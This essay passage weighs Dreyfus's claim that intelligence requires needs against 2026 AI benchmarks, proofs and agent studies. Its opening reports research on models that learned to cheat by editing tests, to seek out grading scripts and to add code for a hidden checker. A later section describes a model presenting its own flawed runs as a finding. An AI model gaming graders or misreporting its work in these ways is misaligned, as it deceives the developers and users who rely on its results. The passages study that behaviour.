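Højmark and colleagues also tested two models that another organisation, Redwood Research, had trained on coding tasks in a way that led them to cheat by editing the tests. When OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b chose between two ways of writing a loop, the average gap in the grader's favour rose from 33 points before this training to 86 points after it. For Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

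This is strong evidence that training can instil an aim that nobody chose. It comes from a single training run, mostly on short tasks, and the method can't show whether a model pursues approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. But it is hard to say that the aim belongs to the developers, as Jaeger says a program's goals do, because the late version often acted against what it had read about their wishes.

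The aim isn't a need either, because nothing bad happens to the model if it gets a low grade, and in these tests no further training depended on the result. The closest comparison may be with Adler's bacteria, which swim towards some chemicals that they can't use as food. In both cases, a tendency that once led to success continues where it no longer brings any benefit.

### Steering or noticing?

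An aim can settle a choice between options already noticed, as when a person picks the cheaper of two hotels. It can also affect what gets noticed, as when a gambler reads an obituary and thinks of a race. Dreyfus's argument, including his objection to utility functions, is mainly about the second effect.

Højmark and colleagues mostly measured steering. A model that writes code has to use some kind of quotation mark, and the documents had told it what each party prefers. But some of their other observations look more like noticing. Versions of o3 searched for or opened the grading script in up to a third of attempts on tasks designed to reveal this behaviour. In one example, which the researchers picked for its clarity, a model added an unrelated piece of code to its answer because a hidden file in its workspace checked for it. The file was relevant only to getting a high grade, and the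 model found it and understood what it meant.

Some evidence also comes from inside a model. Højmark and colleagues describe Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 represents tasks that are easy to cheat on differently from other tasks, and that the difference grew during training. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and its reward fell. So training seems to have affected how the model represents a situation, as well as which action it chooses.

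If two gamblers are equally eager to win and only one thinks of the race, that one probably knows more. The early and late versions of o3, however, had read the same documents, and further reinforcement learning still made the later version respond to them more. Højmark and colleagues considered several other explanations, including that the later version was just better at recalling what it had read, and found that none adequately accounted for the change.

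However, recall was a general problem. Models that could state the grader's preference when asked directly often failed to recall it during a task, and the researchers suspect that this happens more in complicated settings. This is a new form of Taylor's difficulty. People have the same trouble, and nobody has measured whether hunger would improve a model's recall.

A better experiment would train several copies of one model towards different aims, have them work through the same long, untidy set of documents, and record which details each copy picked up without prompting. Højmark and colleagues already have suitable models. To check their method, they used versions of gpt-oss-120b that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leaders. They tested whose preferences these models followed, but not which details the models noticed.

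Including situations unlike any in training would be just as important. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model that pursues a grader's approval has nothing definite to pursue when there is no grader. Hunger doesn't have this limitation, since people get hungry wherever they are. Rewarding a model for finishing many different kinds of task might give it an aim that applies almost as widely, but it might also teach the model to look for a grader everywhere.

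## What do the abilities and failures of current AI systems show?

Some people who linked intelligence to needs also predicted which tasks machines would fail at. Near the end of *What Computers Can't Do*, Dreyfus sorted intelligent activities into four kinds. He thought programmers could deal with the first two, some of the third and none of the fourth.

| Kind of activity | Dreyfus's examples | What he thought programs could do | Late 2026 |
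|---|---|---|---|
| Associations, where meaning doesn't matter | Mazes solved by trial and error, word-by-word translation | All of it | Routine |
| Simple formal problems, which a known procedure solves | Noughts and crosses, proofs by a mechanical method | All of it | Routine |
| Complex formal problems, with exact rules but too many possibilities to check | Chess, Go, proofs for which no mechanical method exists | Some, using rules of thumb to narrow the search | Programs beat every human at chess and Go, and AI has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis |
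| Informal problems, which depend on a situation nobody has spelled out | Riddles, translation in context, open-ended problems, recognising varied or distorted patterns | None | Good translation and good answers to most riddles, but uneven results on open-ended problems and vision |

In 1972, Dreyfus took the lack of a computer chess champion as a sign that the third kind was in trouble. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by examining about 200 million positions a second. Dreyfus had said that progress would require something like a master's ability to see promising and threatening areas on the board, which he doubted a digital computer could have. He may have been right about how masters play, but AlphaZero, a program that learned chess as well as Go by playing against itself, seems to have learned to do something similar. It beat the best conventional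 chess program of its day while examining roughly a thousandth as many positions a second.

He also thought that the fourth kind was different in nature from the third, as well as harder, and that it comes first in a child's development. Machine translation was good enough for everyday use by the late 2010s, but the Riemann hypothesis was not settled until November 2026. A reader of the table might have expected machines to prove very hard theorems long before they could translate a novel.

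A defender of Dreyfus can point out that the table is about programs whose rules people write. Dreyfus left open what a machine might learn from examples, so good translation by a neural network doesn't refute his argument about rules. That success is harder to reconcile with what he said about needs. He agreed with another researcher that choosing how to look at a problem is a creative act, and that the programmer performs it. He saw no hope at the time of doing without the programmer, because nobody knew how to give a machine needs.

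ARC-AGI-3 comes close to testing this, because it is a set of small video games without instructions, and the player has to work out the rules and what counts as winning. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in 2026, the newsletter Latent Space reported that the model scored 99.9%. The designers decided what counts as winning, and the game shows when a level is complete. But the model started without knowing what it was looking for, a bit like the restless baby who hasn't yet discovered milk.

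### Two later predictions

The philosopher Ragnar Fjelland revived Dreyfus's case in *Why general artificial intelligence will not be realized* (2020). He argued that much of what people know is tacit, so they can't put it into a program, and that computers are not in the world. He thought computers won't have humanlike intelligence unless they grow up, belong to a culture and act in the world.

The word "humanlike" makes that conclusion hard to test. His point about tacit knowledge is easier to test, and the evidence has gone against it. Nobody can write down complete rules for when a sentence sounds natural in French, yet language models learned to write natural French from examples.

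In *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), the AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith argued on mathematical grounds that nobody can build a machine with intelligence equal to ours. They described human intelligence as an ability of a complex system, the brain and nervous system. They argued that a machine would need a mathematical model of such a system to match our intelligence, but that these systems keep changing in ways no model can capture well enough to run on a computer. They inferred, among other things, that machines would not master human conversation.

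In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025), Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had judges chat for five minutes with a person and a machine at the same time. When they told GPT-4.5 to play a particular character, the judges took it for the human 73% of the time. Landgrebe and Smith kept their conclusion in the second edition of their book that year. They could fairly say that five minutes of chat doesn't show mastery. But their argument seems to need the premise that a machine has to model the brain to match what the brain does, and a language model has no equations for anyone's nervous system.

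They could reply that a language model only learns patterns in old text and will fail when the world changes. Forecasting tests this, because the forecaster has to answer before anyone knows the outcome.

### Forecasts, proofs and robot arms

Ben Wilson (December 2026), in "FutureEval Summer 2026 Results", compared ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on the forecasting site Metaculus, using questions that covered May to August 2026. The team of professionals led the team of bots by 0.26 points per question, which is a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but a year before that it was 20 points.

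Metaculus has made such comparisons using the logarithm of the probability that each side gave to what happened. On that scale, a lead of 20 points is like giving the right answer a 61% chance when the other side gives it 50%, and a lead of 0.26 points is like giving it 50.1%.

Dreyfus allowed that a program with only the standard facts about horses might beat the average gambler. Professional forecasters are much tougher opponents, because they are presumably good at noticing the odd fact, such as the death of a jockey's mother. If the bots had a serious problem with relevance, it would be surprising for their overall score to equal the professionals'. The bots may still miss such facts more often, and make up for it on the many questions that depend mostly on how often similar things have happened before. Someone could check this by comparing scores on only the questions that a single unusual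 fact decided.

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how the prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI reported in November 2026 that the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge had released a proof on 20 November, found with the company's model Claude. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day. According to Zvi Mowshowitz's "Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis" (November 2026), Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

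Nobody could have given Claude a list of the relevant facts, since mathematicians had been looking for them for 167 years. So a system can find out what is relevant to a very hard problem without hunger or fear. But people had chosen the problem, and Alpöge steered the early work. Mathematics is also the field where success counts least against the thesis, and Turing listed it in 1948 as a field suited to a machine without a body.

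Tan and Jaiswal argued in *The Path to AGI Goes through Embodiment*, an essay from before 2025, that embodiment is both necessary for general intelligence and the way to demonstrate it convincingly. Yet Claude Fable 5.2, which was developed without a body, scored 64.9% on RoboDojo, a test with a simulated two-armed robot, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. That was better than most systems built specifically to control robots. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, had scored 27.6%. A simulation leaves out a lot of what makes real objects difficult to handle, but the result suggests that a system can learn a good deal about using a body before it has one.

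### How many mugs have no steam?

The same models make mistakes that look absurd. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that people find easy. In one, the model has to count the coffee mugs at the front of an image that have no steam rising from them. In another, it has to name the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign.

The best five of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to be right on every repeated try and close variant of a question, the average for those five fell to 85.8%. Some of this drop is expected, because a model that is right 97% of the time will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time if its mistakes are independent. Kelly and colleagues built the exam from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong in May or June 2026,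 so the results don't measure how common such mistakes are in ordinary use. Vision accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with vision than with text.

Having no use for coffee probably doesn't explain why the models are bad at this. Someone who wants a hot drink will notice the steam, but people who hate coffee can count the mugs too. The models also make the mistake after the question's writer has solved the relevance problem for them by saying that steam is what matters.

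Researchers who have sorted such failures by cause mostly attribute them to errors of perception. *TuringSpace* (2026) tested models on interactive versions of the puzzles that websites use to keep bots out. Misreading the picture caused 57.1% of the failures, and misjudging depth was the leading cause for every model. The category closest to the relevance problem, "wrong criterion", covers attempts that pursued the wrong thing. It accounted for 39 failures, compared with 152 for depth. GPT-6 Astra failed 97 of 375 attempts and Google's Gemini 4 Argon failed 153. Errors of perception made up 39 of Gemini's 56 extra failures. Neither model has needs, so needs can't explain this difference in perception.

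*Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) sorted 8,573 failures by 24 models in a similar way. Again, the largest group, at 53%, came from misreading what was plainly in the picture. Another 41% involved things the picture didn't show, such as a hidden quantity, an earlier event or somebody's motives. Errors about motives are only one part of this second group, though one would expect them to dominate if the models failed mainly because they lack goals.

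A missing body explains these errors better than missing needs do. In a 1963 experiment, Richard Held and Alan Hein raised kittens in the dark, except for some hours each day in a lit drum. In each pair, one kitten walked around, and its movements carried the other in a basket. Both saw much the same things, but only the kittens that walked learned to judge depth normally. The passengers presumably got just as hungry, so they lacked movement rather than needs.

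*An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) may show something similar in machines. Its puzzles require looking at a picture repeatedly, for example to count its separate regions. In July 2026 the best model, GPT-5.5, solved 9 of 85, while people averaged 96.1%. Newer models may do much better, but *HumanSightBench* (2026) still found consistent weaknesses in November on tasks that people find easy. But a program could learn to look again without a body, by examining one part of a picture at a time. Machines also have a more ordinary reason to see badly. They learned about pictures largely from captions, which rarely mention details such as whether a mug is still steaming.

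### Which findings matter?

The failures of judgement are a more serious test of the thesis. The research group Epoch AI gives models real tasks from its own work and grades them as it would grade an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in an October round, the best models met 65% of the requirements on average. They did better on clearly defined tasks, such as data analysis, than on open-ended ones.

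In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but limited the length of their output so tightly that 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models' abilities. When Hong and colleagues asked for a graphic in Epoch's style, Claude Fable 5.1 included far too much information, while a human designer drew a simple chart.

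*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) found that none of six models met the employee standard on any task. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also rated their own output higher than better work by people.

A June test of long office projects, with thousands of scattered emails, messages and transcripts, produced the failure most like overlooking the obituary. Claude Fable 5 did best, but met every requirement in just 3% of the 91 tasks. According to The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work*, stronger models met the obvious requirements but missed details that could only be found by piecing together several sources.

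A lack of needs could explain these failures, but so could the way developers train models. A computer can check a proof or run a program, so developers can give a model extensive practice at writing both. It is much harder to score a model's choice of research question or its taste in charts. Both explanations predict strong proofs and poor judgement, so this pattern alone isn't enough to choose between them.

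Comparing models with each other is more informative. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are about level on Epoch's general index of ability, but on Epoch's own work Astra averaged 65% and Fable 82%. If the October and November rounds are comparable, Anthropic's model also improved by 17 points between versions, while OpenAI's did not change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, complains that the new Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty with what the user wanted. He adds that it is very good at producing what an automatic grader will rate highly. Since neither model has bodily needs, these differences must come from how the companies built and trained them. Training without such needs may still stop short of the human standard, but nothing so far indicates where.

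People also have to learn to do Epoch's work. A new graduate has all the needs of a living organism and would probably still make some of the same mistakes. People who learn to treat 22% blank answers as a fault in the set-up have usually made that sort of error before, or seen a colleague get caught making it. If the machine lacks something here, it looks more like the apprenticeship Collins describes than a bodily need such as hunger.

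### When nobody sets the question

The best evidence for the thesis comes from AI systems that have to choose their own aims. *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work*, in Times Higher Education, describes an experiment in which 936 AI agents did research for 12 weeks. People chose broad themes, and the agents chose the hypotheses, designed the studies and published 936 of them. In a blind comparison with recent papers by people, the agents' work scored higher for rigour and clarity but lower for novelty and significance. A new method, concept or type of problem appeared in 89% of the human papers and 20% of the agents'. Without human direction, the agents tended to study small models and slight variations on existing tests.

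We would expect this if the agents had no interests of their own. The comparison may make people look better than they are, though, since researchers drop many dull ideas before they post a paper, and there were as many published studies as agents. Small models also take few resources to study, for people as well as for machines.

AI agents still struggle to come up with new ideas when they are given a goal. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) asked agents to invent a training method as good as one that people had recently published and the agents had never seen. The agents had a clear aim and thousands of dollars' worth of computing time, but their best attempt achieved only 15% of the published method's improvement. So at least some of the shortage of new ideas isn't caused by difficulty in choosing goals.

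OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that agents inside the company completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to the Russian technology site iXBT (2026), staff said that people came up with most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, though one researcher said that an agent had suggested important ones. Another researcher was confident that they could judge which ideas deserve attention better than an agent could, but not at all confident that this would last.

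### The claim that general intelligence has arrived

In the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, two philosophers, a computer scientist and a linguist look at much the same mixture of successes and failures and conclude that general intelligence is already here (Chen, Belkin and colleagues, 2026). They define it as enough breadth and depth of ability, and take people as the standard for "enough". General intelligence therefore doesn't require perfection or complete knowledge, since no person has either.

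They group the evidence into three stages, Johnson explains in a summary for the University of California. The first is ordinary conversation and basic literacy. The second is expert work, such as winning gold medals at olympiads and solving doctoral-level problems in several fields. The third is revolutionary discovery, which they don't require because few people ever achieve it. They judged that the best language models had reached the second stage. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis nine months later is a strong candidate for the third.

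In reply to the objection about bodies, Chen and colleagues argue that people wouldn't deny intelligence to an alien who could communicate only by radio. They also mention Stephen Hawking, who for years dealt with the world mostly through text and synthetic speech. Like Sacks's patient Madeleine, Hawking shows that a thinker can manage without much movement. But Hawking had needs and a childhood, and could walk until adulthood, so his case doesn't test the other parts of the 1988 claim.

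Their reply about agency comes closer to it. They grant that language models don't form goals of their own and generally act only when somebody asks. But they compare the models to an imagined oracle at Delphi that answers every question correctly and never speaks first. They say such an oracle would be intelligent without being autonomous, even though people are usually both. This seems right if intelligence means breadth of performance. Dreyfus and Dreyfus would ask how the oracle came to know which facts bear on a question, and the commentary's answer is essentially that the models can pick out the relevant facts, whatever the explanation.

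The replies mostly reject this standard. Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, argues that good performance on separate tasks isn't general intelligence, and that the commentary changes the term's historical meaning. *Turing cycles* (2026) objects that the commentary moves from "general intelligence" to "artificial general intelligence" as if they were obviously the same.

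Salvaggio (2026) argues in *The Illusion of AGI, or What Language Models Can Do Without Thought* that it is circular to treat a language model's text as evidence of thought, because engineers design these models to produce text that looks like the work of a thinking person. He would say that a model only behaves as if it knows the law. For him, intelligence is an inner state that includes an impulse to raise doubts and settle them.

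The charge of circularity is fair against tests in which a judge reads some text and forms an impression. It doesn't work against a forecast or a proof in Lean, because whether the forecast comes true or the proof checks doesn't depend on anyone's impression. Salvaggio more or less accepts this for computer code, which either runs or doesn't. His best examples are tasks like consoling a lonely person, or writing about police brutality without having been hit with a baton. These may well need a life like ours, but many people would also be bad at them, and nobody concludes that those people lack general intelligence.

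### Are the purposes borrowed?

A supporter of the 1988 claim can accept every success described here and still say that all of them involve human purposes. People wrote the data about what mattered to them. They also write prompts to get something they want, such as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, and decide which answers graders should reward. Salvaggio makes a similar point when he calls the human "the first and last node in the network".

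In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Claude Fable 5.2 to start a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year and take no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Ma and Narayanan had imagined an agent much like this one. Fable considered 22 ideas and settled on a newsletter telling equipment sellers which parks and water projects were about to get money. It read the public agendas of 201 local governments to produce the first issues. The post shows a plausible plan but no profit. Still, Fable found its own way to look at the problem, and people supplied only the desires behind the business, Mollick's for money and the sellers' for customers.

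This defence weakens the original claim considerably. According to the 1988 article, a network that learned for itself would have to share our needs and vulnerability. If borrowed purposes are enough, the machine only has to learn from, or work for, creatures that have needs, which is roughly Collins's position on bodies.

People borrow goals too. A lawyer takes on a client's purposes, and the bookmaker's clerk works towards somebody else's. According to the 1988 sentence, people also pick up goals from their culture. A supporter can answer that people have wants of their own before they borrow any, as the baby does before it learns to point. That difference is real, but it matters here only if having such wants first makes the borrower think better.

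In its weakest form, the defence says just that there would be no such machines if people hadn't wanted them. This is true, and it is equally true of bicycles. A form worth testing would predict that machines do worse as human purposes become harder to borrow. Researchers can check this by removing one source at a time:

- **Data.** AlphaZero reached superhuman strength without seeing a single human game, though chess and Go are small worlds with rules that people supplied.
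- **Graders.** A proof checker and the outcome of a forecast don't depend on anyone's taste, and machines do very well by both standards. People still decided that proofs and forecasts were worth having.
- **Prompts.** The 936 agents had only broad themes to go on, and their work was much less original than people's.

So the prediction holds up best for prompts. To refute it there, a group of agents would have to choose its own questions for a long time, in a field where people haven't already said what is interesting, and produce results that matter as much as those of human scientists. People would have to judge the results, but this wouldn't spoil the test as long as the agents couldn't find out beforehand what the judges liked. The judges' purposes would then play a part only in recognising a success after the agents had reached it.

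A supporter would also have to say in advance how much borrowing is too much. If any trace of human choice counts, no result could go against the claim, because people will have built the machine. Chen and colleagues make a similar complaint about AI sceptics who revise their hypotheses after each new success. Opponents of the claim also need to say in advance what would count against their view. If developers spend several years training models to choose good questions, and the models improve at everything else but not at that, it would be reasonable to suspect that something other than training is missing. Even then, the missing element might be curiosity or a place in a community of scientists, and only a further experiment could show that it had anything to do with food or injury.
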